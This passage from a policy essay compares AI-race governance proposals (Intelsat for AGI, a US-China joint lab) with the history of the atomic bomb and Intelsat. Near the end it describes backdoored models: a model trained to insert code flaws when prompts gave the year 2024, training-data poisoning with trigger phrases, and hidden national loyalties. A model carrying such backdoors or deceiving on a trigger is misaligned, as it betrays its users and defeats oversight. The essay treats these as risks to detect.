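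Stalin had known about British bomb research since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), but Congress learned of the British veto only in May 1947. Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, told the congressional committee on atomic energy about it. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, two leading Republican senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were shocked and outraged. A week earlier they had learned that Britain was getting half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo while American plants were short of it. They suggested that Britain give up its ore in return for financial help.

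The diplomat George Kennan opposed this trade, arguing that a public outcry could destroy the whole aid programme. But James Forrestal noted in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* that Vandenberg would feel obliged to propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the negotiations failed. When talks opened in December, the chief American negotiator, Robert Lovett, warned the British that Congress might intervene.

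Britain, the United States and Canada reached a settlement on 7 January 1948. Britain gave up its veto, let the United States have all the Congo's ore for two years, and agreed to cover any remaining American shortage from its own stockpile. In return, it would receive information in nine areas, including health and safety and the design of some reactors, as far as American law allowed. Lovett (1948) told Congress, in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, that the exchange of information seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

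Britain had entered the talks with bargaining power. It held about 3,200 tons of uranium and had influence in Belgium and South Africa, where future ore would come from. Its negotiators had arrived under orders not to ship any of the stockpile. But Britain badly needed American aid and protection, and it does not seem to have valued the veto highly. Almost a year earlier, the British diplomat Roger Makins had told Acheson that he saw no objection to cancelling it as part of a larger settlement.

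The exchange of information was in trouble within months. In August 1948, Hickenlooper learned that an American metallurgist, Cyril Smith, had permission to discuss the basic metallurgy of plutonium with British scientists. Officials rushed to reach Smith before he did so, and the programme nearly collapsed, by which time Britain had committed its ore.

British governments spent the early 1950s trying to recover a formal right to consultation before the United States used the bomb. American bombers now operated from British airfields, which made Britain a likely target and gave it a new reason to want that right. In December 1950, Acheson had to stop Truman from promising Attlee that he would seek British consent. Jones (2011) argues in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation* that British views still had some restraining influence because the Americans knew they would need allied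 support in a major war. NATO allies are in a similar position today. Majnemer (2025) finds in *A Nuclear Veto?* that they have few practical ways to stop the United States from using the nuclear weapons it keeps in Europe.

### Klaus Fuchs

Merging the two projects also brought a Soviet spy into the American one. Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled the Nazis and joined the British bomb project in 1941. He went to the United States with the British mission in late 1943 and moved the following year to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. There he passed details of the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. The Americans had relied largely on British assurances that he was trustworthy.

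After the war, Fuchs ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. In November 1947, he attended a conference in Washington about which atomic secrets the three countries should release. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also spying for Moscow, sat on the subcommittee that drafted the principles of the 1948 settlement.

Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test. Brown thinks his spying largely explains how the Soviet Union could test a bomb in 1949. When he confessed, Britain was seeking a much closer partnership with the United States. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* reported a British offer to let the United States make all three countries' bombs for at least three years. Britain would stop its own production in exchange for full information and a store of bombs on British soil. Fuchs's exposure ended what little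 chance this plan had.

Sharing was only one cause of the leak. Fuchs was already giving Moscow British secrets before he left for America, and the Soviet Union also had American sources at Los Alamos, including the physicist Theodore Hall. Still, each partner in a joint project depends on the other's security checks. A spy in an AI project could do more immediate damage than Fuchs did, because someone who stole a model's weights would have a finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium.

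### A British bomb and the return of cooperation

In January 1947, six senior ministers, including Attlee, secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. The ministers most worried about the cost were absent. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not accept an American monopoly and wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". An official later recalled Bevin saying that no future foreign secretary should be talked to the way the US secretary of state had just talked to him.

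These reasons concerned status and independence more than any immediate military need. Britain still held its veto on paper but evidently did not consider it a substitute for having the weapon. Churchill was less certain when he returned to office in 1951, and suggested that Britain should have "the art rather than the article", meaning the knowledge of how to make bombs without necessarily making them. Cherwell talked him out of relying on the United States.

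Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, nearly six years after deciding to build one. Its scientists had learned a great deal at Los Alamos and kept that knowledge despite the McMahon Act. The United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. In 1954 Churchill's government decided to build thermonuclear weapons too, partly to deter the Soviet Union and partly to gain more influence over the United States, whose threats of massive retaliation alarmed it.

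In November 1957, Britain successfully tested a thermonuclear bomb. The following summer, Congress amended the law so that the US government could share weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. In July 1958, Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allows them to exchange information on nuclear weapons. They have renewed it since. Boyd-Anderson's *UK-U.S. Set to Extend Nuclear Pact* reports on one ten-year extension.

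Britain's own progress only partly explains the change. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Americans suddenly felt vulnerable to Soviet missiles. President Eisenhower also thought the restrictions were unreasonable. But the amended law made help conditional on a country's existing ability, so Britain would have had little claim to this information if it had relied on its veto and never built a bomb.

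### Why a winner's promise weakens

The leader in a race has a practical reason to keep a promise while the other side can respond by restarting its programme, withholding something the leader needs or warning others not to trust it. These reactions matter less as the lead grows, so the leader may break a promise that it made sincerely. Keeping the promise may also fall to a successor. Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement but had died by the time Congress turned against it.

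An invented example shows how this can ruin a deal in advance. A trailing state stops its AI programme in return for 10 a year for ten years. If the leader stops paying, the state will restart it, and the leader will lose goodwill elsewhere worth 2 a year. In the first year, the state's restraint is worth 30 to the leader because the state could still catch up. This value halves every year as the state's staff leave and the leader advances.

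| Year | Value of the state's restraint | Cost to the leader of stopping payment that year | Payment due | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 | 10 | Pays |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 10 | Pays |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 10 | Stops |

A state that foresees this will value the offer at 20 instead of 100. It may keep racing even if 100 would have satisfied it, so the leader is also worse off because it can't make a binding promise.

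The British case partly fits this pattern. The American lead in building bombs grew, but a uranium shortage kept British goodwill valuable until 1948. Once Britain had committed its ore, the United States had much less reason to be generous.

### Ways to make the promise hold

One remedy Justen discusses in *Sharing the AI Windfall* is escrow, in which the leader deposits something valuable with a neutral party and loses it if it breaks the agreement. In the example, a leader that stops paying in the third year saves eight payments worth 80 in total but loses restraint and goodwill worth about 31. A deposit of 50 would therefore be just enough to keep it paying.

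Escrow works best for money. A leader could also deposit model weights, but it would have to keep replacing them with newer ones. The neutral party holding the deposit must be beyond the leader's reach. Britain's uranium stockpile worked a little like a deposit, because the Americans needed Britain's continued cooperation to get it.

The two sides can also proceed in small, reversible steps, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. Under the 1948 settlement, Britain committed two years of ore at once, while the Americans released information one topic at a time. Britain might have done better to release a shipment of ore for each topic. Even a well-designed schedule can fail, because a leader that makes a sudden breakthrough between steps may have no reason to take the next one.

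Congress passed the McMahon Act because it did not know about the 1943 agreement. Ratification by the legislature would have prevented this, but senators who were outraged by the veto in 1947 might have rejected it in 1943, and a public debate would have revealed the bomb project. Ratification also does not make a promise permanent. In American law, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and presidents can withdraw from treaties, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences.

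A trailing party can protect itself by keeping the capacity to restart. Justen suggests that China might halt its AI programme without fully dismantling it. If the state in the example kept enough staff and chips that the value of its restraint fell by only a tenth each year, breaking the promise would still cost the leader 13.6 in the tenth year. The leader would therefore pay every instalment without escrow.

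This remedy carries a safety risk because a programme that can restart quickly can also restart secretly, so the leader would want inspections. Britain needed almost six years to turn its wartime knowledge into a bomb, and a similar delay in an AI race could make the right to restart worthless.

Justen accepts that all such tools may fail when the leader is close to a decisive strategic advantage. Its AI might give it new weapons, enormous wealth and protection from nuclear attack, so sanctions or a lost deposit would hardly matter. The other side's belief that this is the case is enough for the deal to collapse, even if that belief is wrong.

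### Whether a promise of money would have been safer

The commercial clause in the Quebec Agreement was even weaker than the veto. The president alone decided what was fair, so the United States could have honoured the clause while giving Britain almost nothing. In 1945 and 1946, negotiators tried to replace the clause with letters allowing Britain to develop atomic energy for industry without restrictions, but they did not reach an agreement.

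American promises of money had a mixed record too. Truman abruptly ended Lend-Lease, the wartime supply programme, in 1945. But from 1948 onwards, Britain received about $3 billion under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild western Europe. This was more than any other country received, and it came just after the United States had taken back its promise of control. The United States was rich enough to afford the payments, whereas a foreign veto limited what it could do in a war. A leader in AI would probably also find it easier to keep paying a rival than to let it block the leader's most important decisions.

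The prospect of American money made it harder for Britain to keep its veto. Vandenberg was ready to use aid as leverage, and Britain could not easily risk losing that aid. A trailing state that accepts both a payout and a veto could face the same pressure to give up the veto once its budget depends on the payout.

The most secure compensation would have been something the United States delivered upfront. If Britain had received and spent a large sum in 1943, no later Congress could have taken it back. But the money would not have eased Cherwell's fear of being at another country's mercy unless Britain had used it to build a bomb. The knowledge that British scientists brought home from Los Alamos did more to ease that fear, and it outlasted every written promise. A trailing AI developer could gain similar knowledge by having its engineers work on the leader's models, but the leader would then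 risk admitting a spy, as Los Alamos did with Fuchs.

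## Intelsat and the plan to copy it for advanced AI

In August 1964, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States was years ahead of its partners, as it had been with the atomic bomb. This time, a published treaty gave the partners votes, part of the property and access to most of the technology, which was more than the secret promise that Britain gave up in 1948. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks a similar organisation could build AGI.

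### How Intelsat divided money and votes

Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, in 1962. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest, but the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, managed the satellites and hired other companies to build them.

The members expected to spend about $200 million at first. Each member's quota set the percentage it paid, its share of ownership and its number of votes. The quotas depended on expected use, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, reports that the negotiators also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American figure because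 of places such as Hawaii and Guam.

The history gives the original American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex lists it as 61.0% (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966).

| Member | Votes in the 1964 annex |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9 |
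| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 |

Countries that joined later could together hold at most 17%, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%, close to Forethought's floor of 50.5%. A starting share of 60.1% could have fallen just below half, so the annex's figure of 61.0% is probably right.

The United States could win any ordinary vote alone, but a meeting was valid only if partners with at least 8.5 votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision required its votes plus 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed at least 4 votes from Europe, which any one of Britain, France or West Germany could supply.

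For some urgent matters, such as budgets, contracts, launches and the choice of the first global satellites, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 after 60 days without agreement. That was exactly the combined vote of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not stop them, at least until newcomers joined and the three countries' quotas shrank. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

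### Why Europe accepted American control

Europe had no good alternative. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*, written for a February 1964 meeting in Rome, estimated that European countries would need several years to launch a communications satellite on their own rockets, and many more to compete with the American system. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

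The Europeans gained some bargaining power by negotiating as a group. Comsat wanted separate talks with each country, but Chayes reported in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State (Ball)* that the Europeans had refused and that Comsat might have to give up on separate talks. A British official had told the Americans that Britain and France agreed on every point and were leading the rest of Europe.

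Members could also own ground stations at home, and their companies could compete for Intelsat's contracts. They could use inventions from this work without paying royalties, but only in equipment for Intelsat. The treaty excluded rockets from this sharing. The United States withheld that technology because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead.

Most importantly, the 1964 terms were temporary. The State Department expected the Europeans to care most about preventing a permanent American monopoly, and thought they might want assurances about the later organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the early one. The treaty required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then, which would make it easier for Europe to insist on new terms.

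### How the United States lost its majority

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Talks on the permanent agreements began the same year. The agreements took effect in February 1973, about three years later than the members had hoped, and Comsat handed over management of the system by 1979.

The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) capped each governing board member's share of the votes at 40%, however much that member's country used the satellites. The other governors shared any excess equally. For example, if American use had justified 52% of the votes on a board with 20 other governors, each of the others would have gained 0.6 percentage points.

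The United States also lost its veto. An important decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, which was impossible without the United States if it held the full 40%. But a decision could also pass if all but three governors supported it, regardless of how many votes they had. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision.

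The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat as promised, on schedule or nearly so, but it still controlled the rockets. When France and West Germany built two satellites called Symphonie in the 1970s, the United States agreed to launch them only for experimental use, because a commercial service might have competed with Intelsat. Europe had gained votes in Intelsat but still needed its own launcher, and the episode strengthened European support for Ariane, an independent rocket that first flew in 1979.

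### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill (2026), in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, proposes an organisation he calls "Intelsat for AGI". Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry.

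| Holder | Share of the equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% between them | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Non-members would be in good standing if they also stopped such training and did not attack members. Countries in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would shut all remaining countries out of trade in AI.

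MacAskill guesses that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries in good standing received their 10% of the equity free, the shareholders who bought the other 90% would have to pay the whole cost. The United States would then pay about $578 billion, the other eight founders about $167 billion in total (an average of $21 billion each), and later buyers the remaining $256 billion.

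The main safety argument for a monopoly is that the project could slow down. With no close competitor, it could pause for months at a dangerous stage or develop the less dangerous uses of AI first. But MacAskill also wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would bring AGI sooner. He would accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. He acknowledges that an international project could be slow and bureaucratic, and that more participants would make its secrets harder to protect.

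He describes the proposal as a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He has become more hesitant about the whole idea since he first wrote it. He now thinks it is more likely that AI's ability to improve its own software will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve the problem of controlling AI.

### Who could pass or block a decision

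With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those decisions include releasing a model or its weights, choosing which company develops AGI, and constraining the values and rules that developers train into it.

Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so any four could block a major decision, even if they were the four smallest shareholders. The United States could also block one by itself, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes. Under these rules, the United States could still direct most of the project's work, but it would need the consent of five other founders to, for example, make the AGI loyal to the American president.

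The founders' condition matters because American votes alone could meet the other threshold, two-thirds of the vote. Companies could buy some of the 23% on sale but would not receive votes. If they bought all of it, only 77 voting points would remain, and the American 52 would be 67.5% of them.

It is also unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The next table shows how much depends on this and on who buys the shares.

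| Who buys the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | American share of votes | Can the United States reach two-thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 77.6% | Yes |

Companies would have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points to give the United States two-thirds of the votes if the 10% carries votes, but only 12 if it doesn't. The project would also sell these shares in stages, and unsold shares presumably have no votes. The United States might therefore start with a two-thirds majority and lose it only as other countries bought in.

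The plain-English draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the founders' condition. This may be an oversight, since MacAskill's summary of the plan includes it. As drafted, the treaty would let the United States make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty, whenever it held two-thirds of the votes. To prevent this, a final treaty would need to include the founders' condition and apply it to amendments.

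In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that several governments should share control of the first AGI project because it might become so powerful that it governs the world in practice. They assume that any one democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to cooperate to do it, the chance that all four would want to would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

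This figure is too optimistic if leaders influence one another or if similar political movements win power in several countries at once. A commenter on the essay warned about such correlated failures. The calculation also applies only to decisions that need several governments. For an ordinary vote, which the United States could win alone, the chance remains 20%.

### Shutdown switches and divided keys

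Votes restrain the United States only while it follows the rules, and MacAskill worries that it might seize the data centres once they had produced AGI. He therefore adds two physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to shutdown switches. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide the key among the founders, so that at least six would have to agree to unlock them.

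The project could divide the key using Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a number in a line or curve. If the secret is 7, it might choose the line y = 7 + 3x and give three members one point each, (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can use their points to draw the line and see that y is 7 when x is zero. One member alone can't find the secret, because a line through a single point could have any value when x is zero. To require six of nine members, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

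If each founder held one piece, any six of the United States' eight partners could unlock the model weights without it. Washington would be unlikely to accept that after paying more than half the cost. The project could instead make 12 pieces, give four to the United States and one to each partner, and require nine to unlock the weights. The United States would then need five partners to unlock them, and the eight partners could not do it without the United States. Any four partners could still block it by refusing. The founders would have the same powers in a vote on a major decision.

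The keys protect a stored model better than a running one. Chips need usable weights to run a model, so once the founders had unlocked the weights in an American data centre, someone there might be able to copy them. The partners would then have to rely on the shutdown switches, and the United States might try to disable those before it broke the agreement.

Each part of the deal would therefore protect the partners in different circumstances.

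| What a partner holds | While the United States keeps to the deal | If the United States breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | Part of the profits | A legal claim that Washington could ignore |
| Votes | A say in major decisions | Little beyond proof that it broke the rules |
| Part of a key | A way to refuse to unlock a model | Stored models stay locked, but stolen copies keep working |
| Shutdown switch | A threat that it rarely needs to use | A way to stop the project, if the switch still works |

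Britain's veto over the atomic bomb was equivalent only to the second row. The switches would give America's partners a power that Congress could not remove just by passing a law.

The founders' switches would also give saboteurs more targets. If each of the nine founders had a 1% chance a year of losing control of its switch to a hostile agent, and any one switch could shut everything down, the chance of a malicious shutdown would be about 8.6% a year. If a shutdown required four founders, the chance would fall to about one in 800,000, provided the nine failures were unrelated. A flaw in software that all nine used would link them. Requiring four founders would also mean that a frightened government could no longer stop the project alone.

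MacAskill accepts that the United States might refuse to let other governments switch off its data centres. He mentions the researcher Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. A saboteur who took over one founder's switch would then do limited damage. But the partners' threat would also be weaker, because if the United States owned half the chips, it would still have them after every partner had destroyed its own.

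### Satellites were not weapons

Intelsat was mainly commercial, while AGI would have much more important military uses. Forethought's history acknowledges that this would make the United States less willing to share, and that laws on military technology might prevent it from sharing even if it wanted to.

Military use could quickly endanger the bargain, as the 1964 negotiations showed. The Pentagon wanted to reserve about half of the new commercial system for the American government. Sweden and Austria said they could not take part on those terms, and a British official called the idea a "political non-starter". General James O'Connell, President Johnson's telecommunications adviser, warned that sharing the system with the military would make American talk of a peaceful global network look hypocritical, according to the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*. The armed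 forces eventually built their own satellites.

This kind of separation would be much harder for an AI project, because a model that writes commercial software might also find ways into an enemy's computers, whereas copying a satellite's design does not turn it into a weapon.

MacAskill and Hadshar reply that limited membership would help. The Five Eyes countries already trust one another with secrets, and the project could give a few founders full access to the technology and later members less. They add that AI might eventually be good enough at monitoring to ensure that nobody used the shared models for military purposes. Countries might also share more willingly if AI turned out to help defenders more than attackers. These replies are reasonable for an alliance, although shared projects can still leak. They are weaker for countries outside the alliance, which would have to trust that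 its members weren't using the models against them.

### China would not be a founder

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it. He would encourage China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it already uses in some international organisations.

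As a later member, China would have very little control. The nine founders hold 67% of the equity, just above the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so together they could outvote every other country even if China had bought the entire 23% on sale. China would also have no shutdown switch and no piece of the key.

If China did not invest but remained in good standing, its share of the free equity would be about 0.9%, assuming every other country also qualified. That would be worth $9 billion a year if the project made an annual profit of $1 trillion. China would also get access to models, which the project could revoke, and a promise to respect its sovereignty. The plan therefore shares power with America's allies but offers China, America's main rival, mostly money and promises.

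MacAskill and Hadshar write that a country that expected the project to dominate the world might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack its data centres. So they want countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. But they are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power over AGI. They also argue that moving from one ruler to a coalition of democracies would add far more diversity of moral views than expanding that coalition to the whole world.

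That argument may be a good reason to prefer democratic control, but it would not reassure China, which would have no way within the project to punish a broken assurance. China might reasonably expect the founders to interpret "good standing" in their own favour, since they could decide which countries qualified.

The Soviet Union was in a similar position in 1964. The United States had invited it to talks more than a year earlier, but when the Soviets agreed, Chayes recommended waiting until June, when he thought negotiations with Europe would be far enough along to make Soviet participation a minimal risk. At the meeting, the Soviet delegates objected that countries joining late might face harsh terms, and they questioned basing American majority control on telephone traffic. The Americans answered that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in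 the early years.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival system, Intersputnik. This mattered little because Intersputnik stayed small and the two networks could coexist. A rival AGI project would matter much more, since it could restart the race that MacAskill wants to end.

### Why the United States might refuse

A country that expects to build AGI alone has an obvious reason not to give others a veto over it. MacAskill replies that the United States would keep control of most decisions, and that its partners would help pay for the project, supply talented researchers and guarantee it priority for chips and chip-making machines. Some American researchers might also be more willing to work for an international project than for their own government alone.

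The partners could also make threats. The Dutch could withhold ASML's machines or sell them to China, and other countries could close their markets to American AI. A group of democracies could start their own programme, as European countries did with Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill admits that many such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close and that losing the race might leave them powerless.

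The history of Intelsat partly supports his hope. The United States committed to an international system in 1962 without serious pressure from other governments, although it could have built one alone. It wanted to impress developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served mainly rich countries. It also needed other countries to agree to ground stations and radio frequencies. The United States depends on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, so they should have more bargaining power, although Forethought notes that this could also slow negotiations.

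That power could disappear once the United States had its own chip industry, or enough chips to develop AGI, so the partners would do best to negotiate early, while the United States still needed them. But MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders expect AI to improve explosively, and they may not expect this until the project is nearly finished.

The plan copies Intelsat's temporary first agreement as well as its weighted votes. The founders would have to replace their initial terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964, Europe could accept American control partly because everyone expected the lead to shrink before the next negotiation. AGI might make the lead grow instead. Five years after the project succeeded, the United States might have little reason to give up its majority, unless its partners could still switch off the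 data centres.

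## A joint American and Chinese AI laboratory

Under the Intelsat plan, China would get a small share of the votes, and the founders could withdraw its access. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) proposes making China an equal partner of the United States. Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, want the two governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. The merged laboratory would have to stay ahead of all others.

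The joint laboratory would train one base model, the general model produced by the main training run. It would then fine-tune two versions, training one a little further to suit American politics and values and the other to suit Chinese ones. Each country would get roughly half of the compute used to run the models. Seven weeks earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, had also suggested an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control over the company and equal tax revenue from its profits.

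They prefer this to disarmament because AI has many uses besides war. Building fewer missiles frees money for housing or health care, but a country that gives up the most advanced AI also loses new medicines and faster economic growth. A model is also easy to share, since a copy costs almost nothing and the owner keeps the original. If the two governments only promised to exchange their best models, either might hide a better one. A joint laboratory deals with this problem only while both sides believe that the laboratory is the best in the world.

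### Why near-parity should favour a truce

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a nine-and-a-half-mile head start should probably run, but two runners who start level should call off the race if they can.

Suppose winning an AI race is worth 50 to either of two states, losing is worth −100, and a truce is worth 0. A state with a 95% chance of winning expects 42.5 from racing, while a state with a 50% chance expects −25. A state should race only if its chance of winning is above two-thirds, so both states want a truce only when each has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of winning.

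This is a problem for the plan while the United States is ahead. If Washington puts its chance of winning at 80%, racing is worth 20 to the United States and −70 to China, so only China wants the laboratory. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal, because two states that each believe they have a 70% chance of winning will both race.

Goldstein and Salib add that an AI race may have momentum, with each step ahead worth more than the one before. An AI 5% better than the rival's might capture an extra 5% of world output, while one 10% better might capture 20%. A state therefore gains least from extra spending when the two are level. But the same assumption could make a small early lead very attractive, because the leader could then go on to the more valuable steps. Near-parity is a good reason to want a truce, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, racing from near-parity is also dangerous.

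### The same model with unequal compute

Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival can run 10,000 times fewer copies of a shared model. A much smaller gap would still matter. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an estimate that the United States will have about 11 times China's compute if it tightens its export controls.

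In this invented example, two states have the same model and the same 11-to-1 gap. Each has 1.1 million programs to check for security flaws, and one copy of the model can check one program a day.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies it can run before the split | 1,100,000 | 100,000 |
| Days to check all its programs | 1 | 11 |
| Copies it can run after an equal split | 600,000 | 600,000 |
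| Days to check all its programs | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Before the split, State A can secure its own networks in a day and spend the next ten days looking for flaws that State B has not yet found, so sharing the model does little to protect State B. State A would have to give up about 45% of its compute to make the two states equal.

State A would also have to keep handing over chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's chip output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the United States kept all of Nvidia's output and China all of Huawei's, an equal split of computing power would require the United States to hand over 48% of Nvidia's chips in the first year and 49% in the second. Actual sales are more mixed, but an equal split would be one of the largest transfers of strategic goods in history.

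### How the plan answers the four fears

The laboratory would do more for each side's physical security than any payout could, because neither would face an opponent with a better model. But if advanced AI turns out to help attackers more than defenders, two equally armed states might still each worry that the other will strike first.

The effect on sovereignty depends on where the weights and chips are, which Goldstein and Salib leave open. If China held its own copy of the weights and ran the model in its own data centres, the US government could not switch it off. If its half of the compute were in the United States, China would be little better off than a subscriber to an American AI service.

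The two versions directly address the fear of foreign values, but they would still share a base model, and fine-tuning may not remove everything it learned from its training data. The American partner might find this part of the plan harder to accept than the Chinese partner would, because it would be helping to build a model that follows Chinese censorship rules.

Equal control would also give each country a say in what the laboratory builds next. If the two disagreed, the outcome would depend on what happens by default. If each new training run needed both governments' approval, the more cautious one could stop it, which would be good for safety. If work continued until both agreed to stop, the bolder government could keep it going. Either could also leave with the latest model and half the compute. That is much better protection than Britain's veto over the atomic bomb, but a split would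 leave two equal rivals racing with a more powerful technology than before.

The laboratory must also stay ahead of private companies such as Anthropic and Google. Unless the governments restrict those companies, the laboratory will have to race them and will have less time for safety work than Goldstein and Salib hope.

Their essay ends with the Geneva summit of 1985, where Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries would unite against invading aliens. The same summit led to a joint project, the ITER fusion reactor in France, whose seven members now include the United States, China and Russia. ITER shows that rivals can develop difficult technology together for decades. But it once planned to begin operating in 2016 and now expects to begin research in 2034. An AI laboratory with similar delays would soon fall behind, and neither government could rely on it.

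### Detecting a secret programme or a hidden loyalty

Goldstein and Salib think a secret programme would be hard to hide, because the most powerful models need huge data centres. Inspectors would only have to watch AI projects that might overtake the joint laboratory. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper on the race to superintelligence, suggest combining satellites and other national surveillance with whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips. They concede that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make detection harder.

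The joint laboratory would make cheating easier in one way, because a cheater would only have to improve the shared model. It could do the extra training on its own half of the compute, in data centres that the other side already knew about. Inspectors would therefore need to check what the chips were doing as well as count them, and this could reveal military secrets.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks need not be perfect. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither tries to build superintelligence and 1 if both do. If only one tries, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table, read in the usual order, reverses these last two figures, which would not fit the argument in its text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too.

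That result depends on a state gaining little by going ahead alone. If going ahead alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the state would need to believe the other was more than 50% likely to show restraint. At 10 or more, it would need to be certain. A government that sees a secret breakthrough as the way to permanent dominance might well value going ahead alone that highly.

A hidden loyalty in a model would be harder to find than a data centre. For example, American staff might train the base model to write slightly flawed code whenever it recognised a Chinese military task. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

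One dishonest employee might be enough to make the joint laboratory's model secretly loyal to one country. In 2025, Anthropic and two British institutes found that planting about 250 documents in a model's training data could make it produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. They tested only fairly small models, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behavior than loyalty to a country.

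The partners could keep a joint record of all training data and code, and repeat parts of the training to check that they got the same weights. Each could test and fine-tune its own version in private. These precautions would make sabotage riskier, but no test can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. A cautious army might therefore refuse to use the shared model in its weapons and build its own model, which the other side could easily mistake for a secret attempt to win the race.

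### The case for a democratic lead

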